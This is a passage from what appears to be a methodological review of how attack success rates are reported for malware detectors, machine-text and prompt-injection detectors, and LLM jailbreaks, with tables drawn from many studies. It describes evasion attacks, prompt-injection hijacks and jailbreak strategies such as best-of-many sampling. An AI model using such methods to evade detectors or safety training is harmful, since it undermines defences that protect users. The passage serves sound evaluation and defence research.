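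| Extra training | PGD success (changes up to 8/255) | MalGuise success | Clean detection rate | Estimated detection under MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 61% |
| PGD, changes up to 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 57% |
| PGD, changes up to 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 52% |
| MalGuise, on recent files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 66% |
| MalGuise, on older and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 30% |

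Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. MalGuise has its lowest success rate against the version in the last row, but that version detects less than a third of malware even without an attack, so Li and colleagues recommend the version in the row above.

The estimates in the last column assume that MalGuise does as well on a detector's other files as on the shared ones. It may do better on the other files, because the shared files are the ones that even the weakest detector catches. But the original AdvDA would have to miss 57% of the files it now detects, instead of 12.9%, for its detection rate to fall to 30%.

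The common set has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on which detectors the researchers include. Suppose they add a detector C to the example, and it catches only 200 of the 600 shared files. Those 200 include all 30 of A's losses but only 10 of B's 60. The ASR is then 15% for A and 5% for B, so adding C has reversed their order, although neither detector has changed.

In the AdvDA experiments, every common set is small because one version has a detection rate of only 31.3%. The next weakest version detects 57.5%, so leaving out the weakest could have nearly doubled the sets and changed all the other success rates. Comparing detectors two at a time, on the files that both detect, would prevent a third detector from affecting the result.

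The second weakness is that the set drops every file that any one detector misses. At 0.5% FPR, only 54 of September's 1,337 malware files remained. At 2% FPR, 541 of November's 1,210 remained. In the smallest set, one file changes the ASR by almost two percentage points, yet the averages give all 15 sets equal weight.

The dropped files may also matter most. In each month after the first, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. If detectors miss new families more often, the common set consists mostly of familiar malware, and success rates on it are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle altered versions of new malware.

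### What a stricter threshold does to the success rate

Researchers disagree about whether lowering the false positive rate makes attacks look stronger or weaker. Lowering it means raising the threshold, so the detector catches only the files with the highest scores, which should be harder to disguise. But with a higher threshold, each of these files also needs a smaller drop in score to evade detection.

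Which effect is larger depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose an attack lowers every score by 0.1, and a detector gives 100 malware files scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, it detects all 100 files before the attack, and the 20 that score below 0.6 escape, for an ASR of 20%. At a threshold of 0.8, it detects 40 files before the attack, and the 20 of those that score below 0.9 escape, which raises the ASR to 50%.

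Another detector scores half of the files between 0.5 and 0.6 and the other half between 0.9 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack lets the lower-scoring half evade detection, so the ASR is 50%. At 0.7, the detector catches only the higher-scoring half, and the attack gets none of those files past it. The ASR falls to zero, although the detector now misses 50 files without any attack.

Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tarallo* that selecting files that a detector classifies confidently lowers the attack success rate. They attacked a detector that classifies programs by the system functions they call while running. They planned to use a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the detector could not reliably identify even the original malware at that rate, so they tested much higher rates. One version of their attack bases its changes on a single recorded run of the program,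 and the other on several runs at once.

| FPR | Evading runs, attack planned on one run | Evading runs, attack planned on several |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 154 of 309 (50%) | 82 of 161 (51%) |
| 17.8% | 69 of 141 (49%) | 52 of 82 (63%) |
| 10% | 54 of 115 (47%) | 33 of 57 (58%) |

Digregorio and colleagues report that the number of detected runs falls sharply as the threshold rises. But the evidence for a lower success rate is weak. The first attack's rate falls by three points between the top and bottom rows, and the standard error of that difference is over five points even if every run is treated as independent. The second attack does better at 10% than at 32.5%. The researchers suggest that at very high FPRs the detector treats the added calls themselves as suspicious, which would make evasion harder.

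*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* reports the opposite effect, over lower and more realistic FPRs. When MalGuise could see the detector's scores, it evaded MalConv with 34.36% of the detected files at 1% FPR and 97.38% at 0.1%. Using the conversion from ASR to detection rate, MalConv would still catch about 65% of malware under attack at 1% FPR and about 2% at 0.1%. An older attack's success rate against MalGraph also rose, from 15.55% to 52.30%. The paper's explanation is that a lower FPR requires a higher threshold, and malware can more easily score below it.

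Evasion also rose as the FPR fell in one of the AdvDA experiments. A version trained on weak PGD attacks lost, on average, 18% of the common set at 2% FPR, 27% at 1% and 40% at 0.5%. The common sets at 0.5% contained the most confidently detected files, so the selection effect should have helped the detector there. But the attacker needed a smaller drop in score, which outweighed that effect.

An attack success rate (ASR) published without its false positive rate (FPR) is hard to use, and a correction worked out on one detector may adjust the ASR in the wrong direction on another. Reporting the ASR and the clean detection rate together at several FPRs is safer.

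### Surrogates and query budgets

An attacker who cannot inspect the target detector often trains a *surrogate*, a substitute detector, in its place. How well the attack works depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target and how often the attacker can test files on the target.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured both with Android malware detectors. It combined seven classifier types, three feature sets and two training years to make 42 detectors. Using each of the 42 as a surrogate against each of the 42 as a target gives 1,764 pairings. In the 42 *matched* pairings, the surrogate and target share a classifier type, feature set and training year, but are trained on different apps.

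The researchers ran ten attacks on every pairing. Each attack could submit up to 20 versions of a file to the target, which returned only the label "malicious" or "harmless". REPLICANT, their own attack, uses the surrogate to learn a general strategy for choosing changes to a file and deciding when to submit it.

| Attack | Success, matched pairings | Success, all 1,764 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
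| MEME | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| MAB-Malware | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% |
| PSP-Mal | 63.9% | 59.7% |
| Random changes | 62.6% | 59.4% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| MERLIN | 61.5% | 59.5% |
| AIMED-RL | 58.4% | 56.6% |

The best four attacks keep their order, but the others do not. EvadeDroid falls from fifth place to a tie for last with AIMED-RL, below an attack that picks its changes at random. McFadden and colleagues explain that EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero follow changes in a detector's score, and that a mismatched surrogate's score is a poor guide to the target. This explanation fits EvadeDroid but not AdvDroidZero, whose success rate does not change.

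Both attacks were designed to use the target's own scores, but here they had to use the surrogate's. The table therefore ranks attacks for an attacker who sees only labels, and the order might differ for one who can see scores.

The average over all pairings also depends on the mix of pairings. Only 42 of the 1,764 pairings are matched, and two thirds use different features for surrogate and target. REPLICANT's success rate was 96.6% when only the training year differed, 87.4% when the classifier differed, 78.8% when the features differed, and 73.0% when all three differed. An attacker who knows which features the target uses should expect a higher success rate than the overall 78.8%.

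The number of queries an attacker can make can change which attack works better. McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT's learned strategy with a simpler method, in which the attacker alters files until they evade the surrogate and then submits them to the target. The learned strategy succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the simpler method. But the learned strategy had 20 queries per file and needed up to three, on average, to overtake the simpler method. An attacker who gets only one attempt, because the target blocks anyone who submits malware, would do better with the simpler method.

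MalGuise had a much larger query budget in the AdvDA experiments than REPLICANT had. It could try 40 changes at each of six stages, or about 240 queries per file, and each query returned a score, which is more informative than a label. Its success rates are therefore not comparable with REPLICANT's.

Comparing attacks is easier than comparing detectors in one respect, because attacks that face the same detector at the same threshold share the same set of detected files. McFadden and colleagues also restricted their tests to malware that every classifier detected. Their detectors trained on 2021 data missed an average of 63.8% of the malware from 2022, so this shared set, like the one for AdvDA, leaves out most of the malware an operator would face.

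### The changes an attacker may make

Attacks also differ in the changes they can choose from. The Android attacks insert fragments of code taken from harmless apps. For one set of features, the full list had 3,143 fragments, but AdvDroidZero used a shorter list of 662 changes because it searched the full list poorly. A smaller test ran both attacks with each list:

| Permitted changes | AdvDroidZero | REPLICANT |
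|---|---|---|
| Short list of 662 | 51.8% | 76.6% |
| Full list | 34.7% | 95.5% |

REPLICANT leads by 25 points with the short list and by 61 with the full one. If researchers gave only their own attack the longer list, part of the gain they credited to their method would come from the list. A similar change raised MalGuise's success against MalConv at 1% FPR from 34.36% to 97.76%. The researchers let it insert the 25 most frequently used filler instructions, which don't affect what the program does.

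The permitted changes matter at least as much when researchers test a defence. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors to resist attacks that used half of the code fragments. A version of REPLICANT with full access to the detectors then succeeded on 8.7% of files when limited to the same half, and on 91.3% when it could use all the fragments. The 8.7% therefore describes the detectors' robustness only if attackers never find new fragments.

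### Feature values and working files

A *feature-space* attack directly changes the feature values that a detector computes from a file, while a *problem-space* attack changes the file itself, which must still run and cause harm. Their success rates are not comparable, because many combinations of feature values match no working program.

Against the original AdvDA, PGD succeeded on 100% of the common set and MalGuise on 12.9%. But PGD could alter every pixel without having to produce a program, and it had full access to the detector, while MalGuise had only the detector's scores. The 87-point gap therefore reflects both the kind of change and the attacker's knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

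Digregorio and colleagues kept more conditions the same across their two tests. In both, they had full access to the same detector and could lengthen the program's sequence of function calls by at most 20%. Editing only the recorded sequence worked for 97.4% of 2,708 malware samples. When they changed the programs themselves and ran them again, 57% of runs evaded detection if the attack was planned on one run, and 75% if it was planned on several. Programs behave differently from run to run, so changes that work on one recording may fail on the next.

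The success rates still have different denominators. The 75% is 837 of 1,120 runs. When the researchers let the attack add up to 120% more calls, success fell to 65%, but the number of evading runs rose to 1,018 of 1,571. The larger limit apparently added files that were harder to disguise and that the attack could not have altered within the 20% limit. The "up to 99%" success rate in the paper's summary of its problem-space tests comes from 72 of 73 runs of programs that offered few kinds of calls to add.

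Leaving out files that an attack cannot alter raises its success rate in other studies too. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports that one attack succeeded in 87.72% of all attempts, and in 97.24% when the files it could not improve were left out. The lower figure is the one to use for estimating how much malware would escape.

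Altering a file to evade detection may also break it. *PhantomCall* (2026) and *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* separately report the share of evading files that keep their original behaviour. Multiplying this share by the ASR gives the share of originally detected malware that evades detection and still does harm. If 90% of files evade detection but half of those are broken, only 45% are useful to the attacker. In *Tarallo*, 89% of altered programs kept their behaviour, which the researchers consider a lower bound because some differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

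The test of whether altered malware still behaves as before must be demanding. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that many earlier Android studies checked only whether an altered app could be installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can pass this check even if its harmful part no longer works. The paper's own test compares the app's logs and function calls before and after the change.

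They also found that inserting large pieces of other apps, as REPLICANT does, often makes the app impossible to build. McFadden and colleagues exclude combinations of fragments known to conflict, but they calculate each fragment's effect on the features and test the attack on the resulting feature values. Their 78.8% success rate therefore applies to changes that should be possible in real apps, and it could be lower for apps that have been built and run.

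Some studies fall between the two kinds of attack because they change only feature values but limit which features may change. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) allows changes to 17 of 2,381 features in a Windows dataset. In an Android dataset, it treats all 16,978 features as changeable and alters the 200 or 1,000 most useful.

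They also define ASR in an unusual way. An altered file counts as a success only if the classifier labels it harmless and a second program does not rank it among the most unusual files, usually the top 500, which a human analyst would inspect. The second condition makes success harder, but the denominator is all malware in the original training set, including any that the classifier already missed, which can make success easier.

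## Text detectors whose threshold was set on other data

A threshold that gives a detector a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on one collection of harmless inputs may give a very different rate on another. Text detectors are especially prone to this because text varies so much in length, style and subject.

*Binoculars* detects machine-written text by comparing how predictable a passage is to two related language models. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that when the Binoculars threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token passages, the detector flagged 29% of human-written passages of 10 tokens. A simpler detector, which uses the probability that one language model gives the text, flagged only 1% in the same test.

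When a detector misses more positives on new data, the cause may be an attack, the data itself, or a threshold that no longer suits the data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term *calibration transfer* for a threshold's ability to keep the same false positive rate on new harmless text.

### Separating the attack from the new data

To separate the three causes, researchers need ordinary and altered positives from both the old and the new data. They set the threshold on the old harmless text and measure the false negative rate (FNR) on both kinds of old positive. With the threshold *frozen*, they measure both FNRs on the new data, along with the false positive rate (FPR). Then they *reset* the threshold on some of the new harmless text, check the FPR on the rest, and measure both FNRs again. The figures below are invented.

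| Data | Threshold | FPR | FNR, ordinary positives | FNR, altered positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | set on this data | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| New | frozen | 6% | 15% | 40% |
| New | reset | 1% | 35% | 65% |

Suppose one paper reports the 10% miss rate in the first row and another reports the 65% in the last. The attack accounts for 30 of the 55 points between them. The other 25 come from the new data, on which the detector misses 35% of ordinary positives at the same FPR. A reader comparing the two papers could mistake the whole gap for the effect of the attack.

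With the threshold unchanged, the miss rate seems to rise by only 5 points on the new data, but it stays that low because the detector flags six times as much harmless text as intended.

The attack success rate, measured as a share of the positives detected before the attack, also varies by row, from 22% in the first to 29% in the second and 46% in the third. Operators who install the detector as supplied get the results in the frozen row. They could get those in the reset row by first collecting harmless text of their own.

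Resetting the threshold can also lower the FNR. If a detector's FPR fell to 0.1% on new data and it missed 60% of ordinary positives, a lower threshold might bring the FNR on those positives back to 12%.

Resetting the threshold can't help much when the scores don't separate the classes, as with the network detector trained on heavily polluted traffic. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested 14 detector configurations on social media posts about disasters. The areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, where 0.5 is random guessing. With thresholds set for a low FPR on posts about other disasters, the best configuration caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts.

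### Prompt-injection detectors on indirect attacks

A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in text given to a language model, meant to divert the model from its task. The instruction can be in the prompt itself (a direct attack) or in a document the model has to process, such as an email (an indirect attack). Some applications run a detector on incoming text before the model processes it. A positive here is any text that contains an injection.

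*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, tested three text detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on harmless direct prompts, then used the same threshold on other data.

| Dataset | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| deepset (direct prompts, used to set the threshold) | 263 | 399 |
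| BIPIA (instructions placed in emails and tables) | 60 with harmful content, 150 "hijacks" | 778 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 396 | 398 |
| NotInject (harmless prompts with words typical of attacks) | none | 339 |

The hijacks override the model's task without adding harmful content, for instance by making it answer in another language. They were the hardest attacks for all three detectors:

| Detector | Direct attacks missed | Hijacks missed, frozen threshold | Harmless documents flagged, frozen threshold | Hijacks missed, reset threshold |
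|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100% |

With thresholds set on other data, the detectors missed 69% to 97% of hijacks. These miss rates were only 13 to 16 percentage points higher than for direct attacks, more than half of which the detectors already missed.

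The first two detectors have the same FNR on hijacks, although ProtectAI-v2 flagged almost three times as many harmless documents. It flagged a larger share of the harmless documents (39.7%) than of the hijacks (30.7%). The frozen threshold made ProtectAI-v2 look better than it was. Raising the threshold almost to the maximum score brought its FPR back to 1%, but it then missed 99.3% of hijacks and 98.3% of the attacks with harmful content.

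These results do not isolate the effect of altering an attack, because the hijacks are different attacks from the direct ones and are placed in different text. Biswas came closer in a smaller test, which altered 91 indirect attacks to lower the detector's score. The share of attacks missed rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and from 64.8% to 86.8% for ProtectAI-v2.

However, many altered attacks no longer worked. Only 15.4% of the altered attacks both got past Prompt-Guard-2 and diverted the language model they targeted, compared with 23% of 210 unaltered attacks with the same mix of categories. The higher FNR is therefore not evidence that more working attacks got through.

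For comparison, Biswas used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a detector by asking it whether each text contained an injection. With its threshold frozen, it missed 80.5% of hijacks but flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.909, and Biswas concludes that the threshold was the only problem. This is plausible because the operator could lower the threshold a long way before reaching a 1% FPR. But Biswas reports no FNR for this detector after resetting the threshold, and a detector with a large area under the curve can still miss many hijacks at a 1% FPR.

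The thresholds are imprecise, because an FPR of 1% on 399 prompts is only four prompts. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, set thresholds for detectors of machine-written Kazakh on 391 texts, and calculated that a nominal FPR of 1% then means a true FPR between 0.4% and 2.6%, even on text of the same kind. Biswas gives a 95% interval of 62% to 77% for the two miss rates of 69.3%, but it covers only uncertainty from the choice of attacks, not from the threshold.

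All the indirect attacks come from one source of documents. The median length of the 250 inputs checked was 19 tokens, so the results may not apply to long emails or web pages.

### Machine-written text in 2024

Detectors of machine-written text had the same trouble with thresholds two years earlier. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built the *RAID* benchmark from 14,971 human documents in eight genres, such as news, recipes and film reviews, and texts on the same topics by 11 language models. They tested 12 detectors on the machine-written texts as generated and after 11 kinds of alteration.

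Each detector had a separate threshold for each kind of text, set to give a false positive rate of 5%. For the detector RADAR, this threshold was 0.016 on recipes and 0.997 on film reviews. An operator who used the recipe threshold for reviews would have flagged more than 5% of human-written reviews, probably far more. On some kinds of text, no threshold brought ZeroGPT's false positive rate down to 5%. Even at its highest threshold, it flagged 52% of human-written recipes.

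Dugan and colleagues also measured the FPR at a threshold of 0.5, a common default. For five of the detectors, the table gives this FPR, followed by the detection rates at the 5% FPR. The last two columns show the lowest and highest detection rates among the 11 alterations.

| Detector | FPR at 0.5 | Detected, unaltered | Detected, lowest | Detected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.25% | 85.0% | 4.9% | 96.7% |
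| Binoculars | 0% | 79.6% | 37.7% | 99.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.2% | 73.6% | 34.0% | 98.9% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 66.5% | 56.5% | 66.2% |
| GLTR | 99.3% | 62.6% | 24.3% | 97.2% |

GPTZero's detection rate varied the least among the five detectors, although it caught less unaltered text than three of the others. No single alteration was the worst for every detector, so an average over all 11 alterations would hide Originality's near-total failure on some of them.

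A higher detection rate after an alteration may come with more false positives. The three rates above 97% all come from one alteration, which seemed to make detectors give every text the same label. A detector that flags every text altered this way would also flag altered human text. Checking for this requires an FPR on altered human text, but the published detection rates cover only machine-written text.

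An FPR of zero at the default threshold can be equally misleading. Ozaman ran five public detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh text at their default thresholds. One flagged none of the 1,530 human passages and none of the machine-written ones. Another flagged 81.4% of the human passages. After Ozaman reset the thresholds for a 1% FPR on Kazakh text, no detector caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written passages. As with ProtectAI-v2 on indirect attacks, the detectors' scores barely separated the two classes.

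Detection on RAID soon improved. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* that several contest entries caught over 99% of the machine-written text at a 5% FPR. The contestants could train on every kind of text and every language model in the test, so this result is weak evidence of how well their detectors would work on new data.

### A 2026 result at 0.1%

An FPR of 5% is far too high for a website that screens millions of human posts, so Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) therefore aimed for 0.1% in *NormDetect*. They set thresholds on 3,000 human texts from RAID and counted false positives on 7,521 others. Their detector, NormDetect, flagged eight of these, or 0.11%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.21%. It caught 55.5% of 600 machine-written texts, most of them altered. Binoculars flagged seven human texts and caught 41.3% of the machine-written ones,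 or 50.5% with a step that cleans the text first.

Binoculars detected 75.5% of unaltered machine-generated text at this strict threshold, close to the 79.6% that Dugan and colleagues found at a 5% FPR. But the alteration that raised its detection rate to 99.1% in their tests lowered it to 2.0% here.

Both results can be right. Cui and colleagues report that this alteration leaves the average score only slightly on the human side of their threshold. A threshold for a 5% FPR is looser, so the same scores could still fall on the machine side. The new figure is rough because only about 50 of the 600 texts have each alteration, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of 97 points. A reader could not tell whether the alteration helps Binoculars or defeats it without knowing the FPR.

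DeBERTa-v3, a language model that the researchers trained as a detector, had a detection rate of 82.8%, higher than NormDetect's, and flagged only seven human texts. Cui and colleagues ranked it lower because they required the upper limit on the true FPR, at 95% confidence, to be at most 1% for every kind of text. DeBERTa-v3's highest limit was 1.20%, for film reviews, where it flagged two of 521 texts. With one flagged review, the limit would have been 0.91% and the detector would have passed.

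A separate rule for each kind of text makes sense, but 521 reviews are too few to tell an acceptable detector from an unacceptable one. The researchers add that NormDetect was also the only trained detector to meet the rule and beat the cleaned version of Binoculars on redrawn samples, which is better evidence than the single review.

### Comparing two papers

To compare two such results, a reader needs to know which harmless text each paper used, what FPR the detector reached on the test data, and how uncertain that rate is. The target FPR alone is not enough:

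| Source | Harmless texts used to set the threshold | Target FPR | FPR on other harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | 14,971, of eight kinds | 5% | not measured |
| Biswas, ProtectAI-v2 | 399 direct prompts | 1% | 39.7% of 778 documents |
| Ozaman, public detectors | 391 Kazakh passages | 1% | 1.6% to 2.5% of 1,530 passages, for four of five |
| Cui and colleagues, NormDetect | 3,000, of eight kinds | 0.1% | 0.11% of 7,521 texts |

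The first row has no rate on other text because Dugan and colleagues set and measured the FPR on the same documents. The 0.11% in the last row was measured on new texts, but they came from the same eight sources as the old ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports rates above the 1% target when detectors were run on real web pages instead of benchmark text.

The relative uncertainty of the FPR depends mainly on the number of false positives, not the number of texts. *IdeaLens* (2026) sets a threshold only if at least 25 false positives are expected on the text used to set it, which keeps the standard error of the FPR to at most about a fifth of its value. This requires 2,500 harmless texts for a target of 1% and 25,000 for 0.1%. The last three thresholds in the table are each based on only three or four false positives.

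Even 25 false positives may be too few if they are related. On the web pages, they clustered within sites, apparently because the detector reacted to page templates. A hundred flagged pages from one site are closer to one observation than to a hundred, so researchers should resample whole sites when calculating uncertainty.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports results for eight detectors of machine-written text with both reset and frozen thresholds. Its main comparison resets each detector's threshold on every test set to give a 5% FPR. A second comparison sets all eight thresholds on the same 2,000 human-written and 2,000 machine-written texts, then applies them unchanged to other benchmarks.

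## Jailbreak success rates and the errors of the judge

A *jailbreak* is an attack that tries to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse. Researchers send the model a set of such requests, and a second classifier, the *judge*, decides which responses comply. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of requests for which the judge finds at least one compliant response.

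Someone who tests a jailbreak has to rely on the judge to label the responses, whereas a researcher who attacks a malware detector already knows which files are malware. The judge has its own false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR), where a positive is a response that really complies.

### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares jailbreak tests with clinical trials. The survival rate in a trial matters because it estimates the rate among future patients. Similarly, an attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attack would succeed on a request drawn from some larger population. That probability depends on which requests the population contains, the attack conditions (such as the number of tries and the model's settings), and what counts as success.

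Two attack success rates (ASRs) can show which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately. For example, two-year survival under a new treatment is not comparable with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients took part. Confidence intervals would not fix this, because they only account for sampling error.

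Papers often leave these choices unclear. Suppose an attacker has two prompt templates, and each works on a different half of the requests. The ASR is 100% if a request counts as a success when either template works, and 50% if only the best single template is counted. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the name "Top-1" for both measures.

### How the judge's errors enter the rate

Let α be the true success probability, and suppose the model gives one response per request. A share α of the responses comply, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α do not comply, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. So

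expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same α of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet their expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. Only one pair of error rates for each system fits these figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
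| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 percentage points less safe only because of the judge's errors. Readers could not detect this problem if a paper reported only the judge's accuracy.

The size and direction of the bias also depend on α. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with system B's error rates overstates α when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above. If only 5% of responses complied, the expected ASR would be 33%, and most apparent successes would be false positives.

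The errors of real judges also vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language-model judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

### Correcting the rate, and when the correction fails

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

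α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates measured with imperfect screening tests.

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled. The uncertainty in these estimates carries over to α. If people label 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant responses from system B, the 95% interval for α is about 9 points either side of 50%, even with unlimited test responses. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, accounts for this uncertainty by resampling the human-labelled responses together with the test data.

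The correction fails when the judge barely distinguishes the two kinds of response, because it then divides by a number close to zero. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, the same 200 labels would give an interval that covers every possible value of α. If the judge flags nothing, either the attack never worked or the judge missed every success. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that only independent human labels can limit the true rate in that case.

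Applying one system's error rates to another can also make a comparison worse. If researchers used system B's error rates for both systems, they would still get 50% for B but 27% for A, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models, using answers to biology exam questions instead of jailbreaks. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased that apparent deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval for the difference then ran from Gemma being 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. On Gemma's answers, the judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 9 points.

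Judges of jailbreaks may be just as weak on difficult responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four models under five attacks. On responses to plain requests, one judge was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model (guessing would give 50%). These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

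People found only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78%, but its counts show that it swapped the two percentages.) The researchers corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful. In one comparison, an attack that samples a very large number of responses had the highest raw ASR but the lowest corrected ASR.

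Multiplying by precision removes false positives but does not add back the successes that the judge missed. For systems A and B, it would give 38% and 45%, which are too low and still unequal. But without labels for unflagged responses, the researchers could not estimate the judge's TPR, which the full correction requires.

### One try against the best of many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

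1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1%, this is about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. As with query budgets against malware detectors, counting many tries is reasonable if a real attacker could make them, but the ASRs of two attacks are comparable only if both were allowed the same number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that broke this rule. The researchers who ran it reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established attack, GCG, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. For each request, they sampled 392 responses with Generation Exploitation (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, but they sampled only one response with GCG. They could have given GCG 392 tries too, because it had produced 500 versions of each prompt while running.

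Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses under each setting. The ASR for a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest *temperatures* (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). The ASR for the best of 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had at least a small chance of success, and many tries can turn a small chance into a likely success.

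An extreme example shows how much the spread matters. Both rows have the same average success rate for one try:

| Chance of success per try | One try | At least one of 49 | All 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for a fifth of requests, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% for every request | 20% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The average success rate of a single try therefore cannot predict the result of many tries. Averages for image poisoning similarly hid which targets the attack was nearly certain to succeed against and which it was unlikely to. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread of success probabilities with a Beta distribution to estimate the probability of at least one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes the rule in the last column, which measures how reliably an attack works. A developer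 worried about a single leaked answer would want the rule in the middle column.

Sampling many responses to a plain request can succeed about as often as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but tried each unaltered request only once, and the unaltered requests had an ASR of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request at a temperature of 2.0 and got an ASR of 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 0.88, and most were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repeated sampling.

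More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge has a 1% FPR and its errors are independent, it will wrongly report a success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries, and on 98% after 392. A model that never complies would have the same ASR as a model that complies on 1% of tries and is scored by a perfect judge. Any correction for a best-of-many test must therefore use the judge's error rates over the whole set of tries.

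### Three ways of judging eight attacks

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests, and judged the responses in three ways. The first, *keyword matching*, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second uses the classifier released with Generation Exploitation. In the third, the language model Qwen3-30B judges whether a response is a refusal, and how specific and convincing it is.

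The average attack success rate (ASR) was 68.3% under keyword matching, 20.0% under the classifier and 26.8% under Qwen3-30B. The ranking of the attacks also changed with the judge. The table gives averages over the three models for four of the eight attacks.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% (1st) | 62.7% (1st) | 2.7% (8th) |
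| PAIR | 91.3% (2nd) | 46.0% (2nd) | 20.7% (6th) |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% (tied 4th) | 0% (8th) | 37.3% (2nd) |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% (7th) | 6.7% (tied 5th) | 52.7% (1st) |

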